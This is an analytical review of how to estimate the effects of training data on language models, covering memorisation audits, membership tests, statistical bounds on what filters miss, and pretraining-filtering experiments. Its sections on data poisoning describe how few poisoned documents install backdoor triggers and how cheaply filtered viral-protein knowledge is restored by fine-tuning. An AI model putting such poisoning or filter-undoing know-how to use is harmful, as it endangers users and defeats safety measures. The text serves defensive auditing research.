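Suppose a developer flips a coin for each of 10,000 documents and trains only on those whose coin lands heads. The coin flips make the two groups alike on average. If documents don't affect each other's scores, the difference between the groups' mean scores is a sound estimate of how much training on a document raises its own score.

Privacy auditors do this with artificial texts called canaries, as König and colleagues describe. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to add it to the training data, then tries to tell from the trained model which ones were added. If the model retained nothing about the canaries, each guess has an even chance of being right. In an invented example with 100 canaries, 70 or more right guesses would then happen about four times in 100,000. The test is valid even if canaries affect each other's scores, because those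 odds depend only on the coin flips. But such effects can distort an estimate of how strongly the model memorised the canaries. Adding canaries also changes the training recipe, and in one kind of audit it lowered the model's accuracy by up to 5%.

One run can also include several experiments, each with its own outcome. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and ran ten experiments at once, which together changed 1.8% of the tokens. In one, they planted benchmark questions with their answers. This inflated the model's accuracy by about one percentage point on questions that appeared four times and by 19 points on those that appeared 144 times. In another, they replaced 0.09% of the data with synthetic school mathematics problems. The model got better at such problems, including some harder than any it had trained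 on.

This design fails if one experiment changes the outcome of another. Bordt and Pawelczyk propose checking for that before the main run by further training an existing model on the experimental data. They found negligible interactions among their ten experiments, and the same check detected known dependencies between benchmarks. But experiments on facts about fictional people and on school mathematics have little to do with each other. An experiment on deception would be harder to isolate from one on flattery.

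### Trends and cutoffs

Unless a coin flip decided which documents went into the training data, those documents may differ from the ones left out. For example, the developer may have removed duplicates from only one group. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, allow for such differences with a method from economics called difference-in-differences. They measure how much the model's score on a batch of documents changes from just before it trains on them to a later checkpoint (a saved version of the model), then subtract the change in its score on held-out documents over the same period.

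Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch's average score rises from −3.00 to −2.80 and the held-out average rises from −3.10 to −2.95. The effect is the difference between the two increases, 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05. Comparing only the final scores would give 0.15, which is too large because the batch was easier to predict from the start.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that if the model had never trained on the batch, its score on the batch would have changed by as much as its score on the held-out documents. This would be false if the batch were mostly code, the held-out documents were mostly prose, and the model were improving faster on code. The method also assumes that a batch has no effect before the model trains on it.

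Lesci and colleagues applied this to Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models memorised more and for longer. All the batches left some trace at first, but many had no statistically significant effect by the end of the first pass through the data. The final batches left the strongest traces, so a developer who has to include sensitive text could put it early in the run. The estimates are averages over batches, so they do not show which documents the model memorised. But they apply to the particular model studied, whereas retraining many models measures an average over runs.

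If a fixed rule decides what goes in, its cutoff can sometimes substitute for random assignment. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) studied tokenisers, the programs that split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary before training. Common tokenisers build the vocabulary by adding one piece at a time in ranked order, and stop at an arbitrary number such as 32,000. The study tested whether including a piece in the vocabulary raises the probability that the model gives to its characters. Pieces just before and just after the cutoff are nearly alike, so a jump in probability there is probably an effect of inclusion. Comparing all the pieces inside the vocabulary with all those outside would mislead, since frequent strings tend to get in first.

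This design, regression discontinuity, assumes that the probability would otherwise change smoothly along the ranking. Inclusion raised the probability of the characters by up to 17 times in small models and by about 2.7 times in models with 850 million parameters.

The same design could suit a filter that scores every document and removes those above a threshold. Such a rule leaves no overlap, but documents just above and below the threshold are similar. The developer would have to retain the removed documents, and the result would hold only for borderline documents, not for the worst ones, which are far from the threshold and were the reason for building the filter.

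### Rewriting part of a run

Nadkarni and colleagues came closer to the ideal experiment by retraining part of a run on edited data. They used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, whose data, data order and checkpoints are public. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, they found the checkpoint at which the model began to answer correctly. They then went back 500 training steps (150 for the larger model), replaced the documents that mentioned both Paris and France, and retrained from there.

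Accuracy on the targeted facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the accuracy of always giving the most common answer for each type of fact. Only a much cruder edit, which replaced every document that mentioned either name (17% to 44% of the documents in that stretch of training), stopped the learning completely. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed with either edit. So the documents that mention both names contributed to the knowledge, but they were not its only cause.

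This design can also measure outcomes other than a document's own score. In another experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions, and both models then showed less gender bias when working out whom a pronoun referred to. Behaviour across many new sentences is much closer to a disposition than a single document's score is.

Repeated runs are necessary even here. Models retrained on the *unchanged* data averaged only 78% to 90% on multiple-choice questions that the model from the original run had answered correctly. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute the variation to the way training is spread across many chips, and they ran each condition three or five times.

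Editing such a short, early stretch may have a different effect from editing the whole run. It could be larger, since the Pythia results suggest that models forget much of what they read early, or smaller, because the model had already read other relevant documents before the edited stretch began.

### Membership tests

A membership test typically predicts that a document was in the training data when the model gives it a high score. Researchers often rate such tests by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member (a document in the training data) scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. A test with an AUC of 0.5 does no better than guessing.

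A high AUC shows that members and non-members have different scores, but training on the members may not be the cause. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines memorisation as the causal effect of including a document in the training data on that document's score. The paper gives a causal graph for each of three ways to evaluate a test.

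| | Multi-run | One-run | Zero-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models the evaluator trains | One per test document | One | None |
| What decides membership | A coin flip | A coin flip | The developer's past choices |
| Arrows in the graph | From a document's membership to its own score | From every document's membership, through the shared model, to every score | As in one-run, plus an arrow from a document's content to its membership |
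| Main problem | Cost | Interference | Interference and confounding |

In the one-run case, Even and colleagues limit interference by assuming that the training method is stable. Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that someone swaps one training document for another. Error stability means that the model's average loss (its prediction error) on new documents changes by at most α. Uniform training stability means that its loss on any other training document changes by at most β. With n test documents, the error in the estimated effect is then, with high probability and ignoring constants, no larger than about

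1/√n + α√n + β√n

The term 1/√n is ordinary sampling error and shrinks as n grows, but the other two terms grow. With 10,000 test documents, sampling error is about 0.01. If α and β are both one in a million, interference adds only 0.0002. If they are both one in a thousand, it adds 0.2, and testing more documents increases the total error.

For some simple models, α is about one divided by the number of training documents, which is tiny for a large corpus. β is small for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. A language model trained only once on most of its text does not fit that text as closely, so an auditor would need another reason to believe that β is small. In a simulation with a simple, stable model, one-run and multi-run evaluation both gave an AUC of 0.561.

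Outside auditors usually have to do zero-run audits, because they don't control any training run. They often treat Wikipedia articles from before a model's cutoff date as members of the training data and later articles as non-members. The two groups differ in topic and style, so a test can separate them even if the model memorised nothing.

The correction starts by training a classifier to estimate, from a document's content, the probability π that the document is a member, called the propensity score. Each non-member gets the weight π ÷ (1 − π), so those that resemble members count for more. The result is the average effect on members. It is valid only if the classifier captures every difference that matters and each kind of member had some chance of being left out.

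Even and colleagues tried this on an image model. Of the pictures in its training data, 90% were clean and 10% had added noise. The non-members had the opposite proportions. If the two groups are the same size, a clean picture has π = 0.9 and a noisy one π = 0.1, so clean non-members get a weight of 9 and noisy ones a weight of 1/9. The weighted non-members are then 90% clean, like the members. The correction lowered the AUC from about 0.72 to 0.63. A reference test, with non-members drawn in the same proportions as the members, gave 0.65.

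The change was larger for a language model. They fine-tuned the smallest Pythia model on half of the titles of the Biden White House's press statements and used titles from the second Trump administration as non-members. Before correction, the AUC was above 0.95, which would suggest the model had memorised nearly everything. After correction, it was about 0.6, close to the result with the other half of the Biden titles as non-members. Most of the apparent memorisation therefore came from differences in language between the two administrations.

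An auditor of a released model seldom has such a reference group, so errors in the propensity scores can go unnoticed. In the simulation where the correct AUC was 0.561, the uncorrected zero-run AUC was 0.669. Correcting with the exact probabilities gave 0.562, but correcting with probabilities learned from the data gave 0.595, which left about a third of the bias. The uncorrected figures are still worse, and in another simulation they implied more leakage than differential privacy, a training method that limits any one document's influence, allows.

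### When no comparable document was left out

Suppose a developer included every page in its web crawl from before a cutoff date and none from after it. For an older page about the events of its time, π is 1 and the weight π ÷ (1 − π) is infinite. Reweighting newer pages therefore can't show how the model would have scored an old news report if it had never read it. In their tests on the largest Pythia model, Even and colleagues kept π between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid numerical errors. This is common practice, but it can hide the problem because it produces an estimate even when there are no comparable pages.

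Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, estimate the effect where comparisons exist and use worst-case bounds for the rest. In an invented case, 60% of the members are pages such as recipes, for which the date makes no difference and newer pages are a fair comparison. The effect of training on them is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40% are news reports with a mean score of 0.70 and no comparable non-members. Without training, their mean score could have been anything from 0 to 1, so the effect on them is between 0.70 − 1 = −0.30 and 0.70 − 0 = 0.70. For all members together,

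lower end = 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × (−0.30) = −0.09

upper end = 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.31

The average effect is therefore in [−0.09, 0.31]. The interval's width, 0.40, equals the share of members without a comparison. An auditor can't guarantee that training on these pages raised their scores, but can rule out an average effect above 0.31.

Unlike the worst-case bounds for the invented industry, an interval of this kind can exclude zero, because it assumes no hidden confounders. If only 5% of the members lacked a comparison, the same figures would put the effect between about 0.03 and 0.08. The auditor could also assume that training on a page never lowers its own score, which is easier to believe than that a filter never makes a model worse. Under that assumption, with 40% of the members still lacking a comparison, the interval would be 0.03 to 0.31.

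Pages that are almost certain to be members cause a milder version of the problem. At π = 0.999, a few comparable non-members may exist, but each gets a weight of 999, which makes the estimate very noisy. Susmann and colleagues let the analyst treat such pages as if they had no comparable non-members, which widens the bounds but reduces the sampling error. Their method tries several thresholds and reports the narrowest interval that is still valid.

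Analysts more often drop the pages that have no comparison and report the 0.05. That figure is correct for recipes, but it doesn't cover the news reports, which may contain the personal details a privacy auditor is looking for.

### Why a document's own score does not bound its effect on a disposition

Even if an auditor knows for certain that training on a document raises that document's own score by 0.05 on average, some document in the collection could still have had a large effect on the model's behaviour.

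It doesn't follow, partly because the figure is an average. If the model completely memorised 500 of 10,000 documents, with an effect of 1 each, and none of the others, the average would be 0.05. König and colleagues list the step from an average to a single document as a separate assumption.

Memorisation is also the wrong outcome to measure for a safety guarantee. A model may memorise a software licence word for word without behaving any differently, or forget the wording of a story but keep a habit it learned from it. In one of Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, planted documents taught the model to repeat its prompt whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. This harmed responses to prompts that had never been in the training data, and the planted documents' scores would not have measured that harm. In another experiment, the model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word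 although it had never seen them in that form. It must have learned them from other text, yet a membership test would count them as non-members.

The within-run comparison also removes the very effect that a safety auditor wants to know about, as in the earlier example of a developer who trains on half of a collection of stories about lying machines. Let b be the score that any story in the collection would have had if the developer had used none of them, s the amount by which the included half raises the scores of all such stories, and m the extra amount from training on that particular story. Then

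included − held out = (b + s + m) − (b + s) = m

The shared effect s includes the effect of any general tendency to lie, and it cancels out whatever its size. Difference-in-differences also removes it, as part of the held-out documents' trend. As a result, the difference m could be 0.05, or zero, even if the model's rate of deception rose from 5% to 25% (invented figures).

Stability doesn't rule this out, because it limits the influence of one document at a time. If swapping one document changes the average loss by at most one millionth, swapping 100,000 could still change it by up to 0.1. The limit also applies to the loss on ordinary text, and a small change in that loss could accompany a large change in how often the model lies. To measure the effect on deception, the developer has to compare two models, or two continuations of the same run, that differ in whether they trained on the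 stories.

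## How many unwanted documents a filter may have missed

To compare a model trained on stories about lying machines with one that was not, a developer needs a corpus without those stories. Developers can filter them out, but filters miss documents. Any claim about the filter's effect therefore depends on how many unwanted documents remain in the text it kept, and nobody has read that text.

### Recall and the missing labels

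A filter's precision is the share of the removed documents that really were unwanted. Its recall is the share of all unwanted documents that it removed. In Webber (2012), *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, the formula is

recall = R₁ ÷ (R₁ + R₀)

where R₁ is the number of unwanted documents in the removed pile and R₀ the number in the kept pile. A developer can estimate R₁ by reading some of the removed documents. R₀ is a missing-label problem. Without any labels from the kept pile, R₀ could be anything from zero to the size of the pile, so recall could be anything from nearly 0 to 1.

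Developers often measure recall on a labelled test set, which covers only the kinds of document that somebody already knew how to find. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology text that could help in making weapons, using keywords extracted from 24,453 documents in an existing collection. A test on that collection would show only how well the filter recognises similar text.

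Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter catches 95% of unwanted documents written like textbooks and 10% of those written like forum posts, and that the test set contains only the first kind. If a fraction s of the unwanted documents in the corpus are written like textbooks, the filter's recall on the corpus is 0.95s + 0.10(1 − s). Nobody knows s, so recall could be anywhere from 10% to 95%, and a larger test set of the same kind would not narrow that range. *DETER* (2026), which filters out medical text and also trains models against medical knowledge, does not resolve what effect missed subdomains have.

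Recall also depends on the standard for calling a document unwanted. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, used one automatic judge to remove 96,000 unsafe images from a collection of 7.94 million, then ran three other judges on the rest. All three flagged 0.1% of the kept images as unsafe, at least two flagged 1.0%, and at least one flagged 14.7%. If every removed image was unsafe, the filter's recall was about 92%, 55% or 8% under these three standards, respectively.

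### The limit from a clean random audit

An auditor can limit R₀ by reading a random sample of the kept pile. If a share p of the pile is unwanted, the chance that n random documents include none of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the largest p at which a clean sample would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if an audit of 3,000 kept documents finds none that are unwanted, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of all kept documents are unwanted (3 divided by 3,000). For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Drug regulators require the same calculation when a trial records no cases of a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

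One of Webber's examples shows how an estimate without an upper limit can mislead. A search retrieves 1,000 of the 4,000 relevant documents in a collection, so its recall is 25%. The other 3,000 are among the 100,000 documents it did not retrieve. About one time in twenty, a random sample of 100 of those contains no relevant document, and the estimated recall is then 100%. The rule of three would have given an upper limit of 3%, or 3,000 missed documents, which is the true number. Webber also points out that people who evaluate their own search have an incentive to keep the sample small, since a small sample is less likely to turn up a miss. Reporting the limit gives them a reason to use a larger sample instead.

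An upper limit on misses gives a lower limit on recall. Suppose a filter removed at least 2 million unwanted documents and kept a billion documents (invented figures). If an audit of 3,000 kept documents finds none that are unwanted, the filter may still have missed up to a million, so recall is at least 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 67%. *SemReuse* (2026), a method for answering queries over text collections, starts from a target recall and calculates how many misses are allowed. To certify a recall of t when at least G true cases have been found, there can be at most G × (1 − t) ÷ t misses. In this example, 95% recall allows about 105,000 misses, and certifying it requires a clean audit of about 28,500 documents.

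A developer has to get G from an audit of the removed documents, because counting false alarms as catches overstates recall. The stricter filter of O'Brien and colleagues removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They deliberately removed too much, so that percentage is a poor guide to how many unwanted documents the filter caught.

### Auditors miss things too

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions about any report of zero events: how many patients the researchers studied, and how thorough their methods of detection were. The rule of three covers only the number. If the auditor recognises a fraction r of the unwanted documents in the sample, each document produces a hit with probability rp instead of p, and the limit becomes

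p ≤ 3 ÷ (r × n)

An auditor who recognises half of them needs twice the sample.

Veterinary researchers routinely make this correction. *Classical Scrapie Did Not Re-occur in Goats After Cleaning and Disinfection* describes a farm where a rapid test had found scrapie in 0.5% of goats. The researchers knew from other work that the test detected only 61 of 117 confirmed cases, so they doubled their estimate of the rate to 1%. They then calculated that they needed to test 280 goats, close to the 300 that the rule of three gives at that rate.

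For text, r is much harder to estimate. An auditor could plant known examples in the sample and count how many the readers catch, but r applies to documents that got past the filter, and those are probably harder to recognise than the planted ones. If the filter and the auditor are language models trained on the same labels, they may miss the same documents. In that case, it is best to treat r as a sensitivity parameter and report the limit for several values of r.

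The formula also assumes that the auditor's mistakes are independent. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance that the auditor cannot recognise a certain kind of document at all. A corpus full of such documents would then pass the audit at least 10% of the time, however many documents the auditor read, so no sample could support 95% confidence. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* states more generally, for animal disease, that certainty would require a perfect test of every individual.

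### What stratified sampling adds

Most filters give every document a score, and the documents just below the removal threshold are the ones they most likely missed. In a stratified audit, the auditor groups the kept documents by score, samples each group separately and adds up the estimates. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends this method for estimating recall. A poor classifier makes the audit less efficient but can't bias it, because people judge every sampled document.

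In a hypothetical collection of a billion documents, one million fall just below the filter's threshold. Of those, 20% are unwanted, and almost all the rest of the collection is harmless. A simple random sample of 10,000 would contain about two unwanted documents, which is consistent with a total of 24,000 to 720,000 in the collection. If the auditor instead draws 1,000 of the 10,000 from the group near the threshold, about 200 will be unwanted, which puts that group's total between 175,000 and 225,000. The developer can then discard the whole group. If the other 9,000 documents, drawn from the rest of the collection, are all clean, at most 333,000 unwanted documents remain.

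Stratifying does not help when the auditor finds no unwanted documents in any group's sample. The upper limit on the total is then three times the largest ratio of group size to sample size, and that ratio is smallest when the auditor samples all groups at the same rate, as a simple random sample does on average. To do better, the auditor has to assume something about where the unwanted documents are. If 10 million documents near the threshold are at least 100 times as likely to be unwanted as the other 990 million, sampling only from the 10 million gives the same limit with a fiftieth of the sample. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* covers such risk-based sampling for animal disease. For a text filter, the assumption is weakest for the documents that matter most, those the filter completely failed to understand, because they will have low scores and so fall far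 from the threshold.

### When 250 documents are enough

Even a limit of 0.1% allows a million misses in a billion documents. Whether that matters depends on how the missed documents affect the trained model.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The backdoor in the pretraining experiments made the model write gibberish. The researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to install the backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect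 them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

In a corpus of a billion documents, 250 unwanted documents is a rate of 2.5 in ten million. By the rule of three, an auditor can rule out a rate that high by checking 3 ÷ 0.00000025, or 12 million, random documents and finding no unwanted ones. If one turns up, the total needed rises to about 19 million. The threshold in these experiments was somewhere between 100 and 250, so a cautious auditor would rule out 100, which takes 30 million random documents with no unwanted ones among them.

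| To rule out, in a billion documents | Clean audit if r = 1 | Clean audit if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (0.1%) | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 10,000 (0.001%) | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| 2,500 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
| 250 | 12 million | 24 million |

In *Bayesian Stratified Sampling to Assess Corpus Utility*, reading 200 government documents took just under half an hour. At that pace, reading 12 million would take about 30,000 hours. A language model could read them instead, and a rich developer could have one read the entire corpus. That would remove the sampling error, but the guarantee would still depend on r and on the auditor's mistakes being independent. Their independence is doubtful here, because 250 documents from one source may all look alike, so an auditor who misses one may miss them all.

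The figure of 250 does not hold in every setting. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, and they did not test whether theirs would survive realistic post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more complex behaviour. They found no effect from 250 documents at any model size and a very weak effect from 2,500 documents in 100 billion tokens, though these results came from single runs. Even if 2,500 is the right number, the audit has to cover more than a million documents.

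A developer also cannot find the threshold by testing the suspicious documents alone. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples and saw no sign of the hidden behaviour. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the behaviour appeared in 72% of responses to prompts with the trigger. With that much clean data, about 500 poisoned examples were enough to produce some effect. They did not test pretraining.

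### When the share matters

Some effects depend on how much of the corpus the documents make up. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall the facts. Models with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them until the biographies made up more than about a quarter of the data. At a 20% share, they still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. The researchers' explanation is that a small model has limited capacity, and training uses that capacity on whatever reduces prediction error most. Larger models start to learn the facts at a lower share.

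The image models of Friedrich and colleagues show the contrast with Souly and colleagues more directly. The same 96,000 unsafe images produced unsafe outputs for 20.6% of test prompts when they were 1.2% of the training data, and for 26.2% when they were 9.6%. When the share stayed at 1.2% and the collection shrank from about 8 million images to 1 million, the rate hardly changed. General quality also seems to depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a language model's performance on clean text worsens roughly as a power of the poisoned share.

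A random audit suits claims of this kind. If a model of a given size learns a subject only when at least 1% of its data is about it (an invented threshold), an audit of 300 documents that finds none on the subject is enough. An auditor who recognises only half of the relevant documents needs 600. Neither number grows with the corpus. The auditor should sample in proportion to length, because 0.1% of the documents can hold 1% of the tokens if they are ten times as long as the average.

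The guarantee covers broad subjects better than single facts. When Gu and colleagues kept the biographies' share of the training data fixed but used fewer of them, so that each one appeared more often, the models memorised many more of them. A model could therefore learn a short recipe repeated thousands of times, even if the same share of the data would be too small to teach it a whole field of knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

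Opinions may fall between the two cases. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that planted comments shifted a small model's preference between two named entities by 3 percentage points when they made up 0.001% of the tokens, and by almost 19 points at 0.1%. Instruction tuning removed most of the shift, especially in larger models. Because there is no threshold below which planted comments have no effect, a clean audit can put an upper limit on the size of such a shift but can't rule one out.

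A clean audit of a few thousand documents can support the claim that a broad subject makes up less than 0.1% of the corpus, for a stated r, but not the claim that fewer than 250 documents of some kind remain. A developer who needs the second claim has to look for the documents in another way or use a training method that limits how much a few hundred documents can affect the model.

### Targeted search

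An alternative to random auditing is to search where unwanted documents are likely to be, using keywords, classifiers or near-duplicate detection. If 250 documents in a billion share an odd phrase and somebody thinks to search for it, a string search will find all of them, which no practical random audit would do.

A search that finds no more unwanted documents does not show that none remain. O'Brien and colleagues kept 91.58% of their pretraining documents without further review because these contained too few of the listed keywords. This reduced the work of filtering, and their models knew much less of the targeted biology. But the documents kept this way had no chance of being reviewed, which violates the overlap condition that every document have some chance. The search results alone are therefore consistent with any share of unwanted documents in that 91.58%, from none to all. A random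 audit can bound the share because it gives every document a known chance of selection.

Running more searches does not solve this. Evaluators usually estimate recall by pooling, which means they count the relevant documents that at least one search system found, so they don't count documents that every system missed. They can also compare two searches. If one finds 1,000 relevant documents, another finds 800, and 400 appear in both, the second search found 40% of what the first did. If it also found 40% of all relevant documents, there are about 2,000 in total. This estimate assumes that the two searches miss documents independently. If both use similar keywords, they will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

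A developer can combine the methods by searching first, removing what turns up, and then auditing a random sample of everything left. The audit gives a statistical upper bound on the share of the remaining documents that are unwanted. The search supports the narrower claim that no remaining document contains any of the listed phrases. This claim needs no statistics because the program checked every document.

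## Experiments on filtering: knowledge and dispositions

A developer who knows roughly how much unwanted text a filter missed still has to find out how the filter changed the model. Several research groups have trained models with and without the text that the filter removes. With enough runs, such an experiment point-identifies the filter's effect for one training recipe, but researchers can often afford only one run per version.

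So far, removing text about a technical subject has reliably made models worse at that subject, but removing text that displays bad behaviour has made some models behave better and others worse.

### Removing a subject from a model's knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the text that their biology filter flagged. The stricter version of the filter removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a final stage of 50 billion tokens, which contained more instructional and specialist text. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

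The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so a model can do fairly well without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, they scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge showed no clear loss.

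Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it on the subject that was filtered out, so the effect of filtering has to survive such training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by post-training methods. One such method, Circuit Breaking, disrupts a trained model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

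O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models still answered them well when given the abstract. Circuit Breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. The experiment therefore supports a claim about what the model knows, but not about what it could do with a search engine.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models on documents full of false biology, expecting this to suppress the correct knowledge further. It often raised the models' scores instead. The team suspects that the false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the test. All of these results are for base models without post-training as assistants, and a better attack might recover more than the team's did.

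A document filter must discard a whole article to remove one paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In the strongest version of the method, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder, and the model never learned to predict the original.

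At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, a 7,000-fold slowdown. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology, with no loss in other subjects.

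The direction of this result is better supported than the figure of 7,000. In this kind of training, compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so the smallest model would have used about 1/870 as much compute as the largest. A factor of 7,000 therefore seems to require extrapolating the trend to models smaller than any in the series.

Rathi and Radford also tested the effect of labelling errors by flipping some of the labels. Even their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Small increases above that rate made the filter much less effective, but once the error rate was high, further errors made little difference. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, since large models can still learn the permitted subjects from what remains. However, this somewhat reduces performance on those subjects, and the largest model in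 the noisy-label experiments had only 521 million parameters.

### A filter that costs $80 to undo

The knowledge result also holds for protein language models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, either including or excluding those from viruses. Filtering made every model worse at predicting viral sequences and had almost no effect on predictions for other proteins.

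The gap grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their predicted effect on a protein, and were scored by the correlation with laboratory results. Between the smallest and the largest size, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. For non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without the filter.

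These averages hide large differences between viruses. In the largest model, the family that includes HIV, the retroviruses, accounted for about 78% of the total drop in sequence-prediction performance. On the mutation test, performance on the family that includes influenza barely dropped. A developer could truthfully say that the filter reduced performance on viral proteins, but that would be of little use to a regulator worried about influenza.

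Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed sequences until they matched the unfiltered ones. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost less than $80. They estimate that one of the fine-tuning attacks by O'Brien and colleagues cost about $50 in computing, so resisting even 10,000 steps of fine-tuning does little to stop someone who has the right data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to get than the computing, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Protein sequences, however, are mostly public.

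The unfiltered twin makes it possible to measure recovery. Maiwald and colleagues point out that Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had left many viruses out of its training data, improved when other researchers fine-tuned it. But nobody knows how good Evo 2 would have been without the filter, so we can't tell how much of the loss the fine-tuning reversed.

The two scaling studies disagree about how recovery changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford used more tokens for larger models, which could affect the result. Maiwald and colleagues also ran each version only once.

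### Removing or adding text about AI

For dispositions, the closest equivalent is the experiment by Tice and colleagues on text about AI. They post-trained all their models the same way, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows misaligned choices on the questions drawn from articles. "Late" means the synthetic documents appeared only in an extra one-billion-token stage at the end of pretraining.

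| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After post-training | After, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Bad examples added late | 74% | 46% | 43% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Good examples added late | 1% | 15% | 9% |

After post-training, the filter's advantage shrank but remained. Tice and colleagues tested each model with four different opening instructions on two sets of questions, and in all eight comparisons the filtered model chose the misaligned action less often, by 4 to 13 percentage points. But all eight comparisons involve the same two models, so we can't tell from them whether another pair of training runs would differ in the same way. The smaller gaps are no larger than the run-to-run noise of about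 seven points seen in repeated fine-tuning elsewhere.

The unfiltered model also started from a checkpoint that O'Brien and colleagues had trained for their biology study. If that run was unusual, it would distort the estimates in both studies.

It is also unclear which of the removed documents affected the model's choices. The blocklist caught documents that used technical terms such as "large language models" as well as documents about evil robots, because Tice and colleagues preferred removing too much to missing something. They measured the effect of removing nearly all discussion of AI, so a developer can't conclude from the result that sinister stories in particular caused the misaligned choices.

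Tice and colleagues wrote the good examples around the scenarios in the article questions, which could have made the examples look more effective on that test. The misaligned rate still fell from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions, for which they wrote no documents. The bad examples raised the rate on the article questions but left it at 40% on the textbook questions.

The good examples also had limits. General fiction about kindly AI companions was much less effective than documents about specific high-stakes decisions. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on the good examples. Before post-training, adding the good examples to filtered rather than unfiltered data lowered the rate from 9% to 4%, but this benefit largely disappeared afterwards.

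### Filters that remove the visible problem

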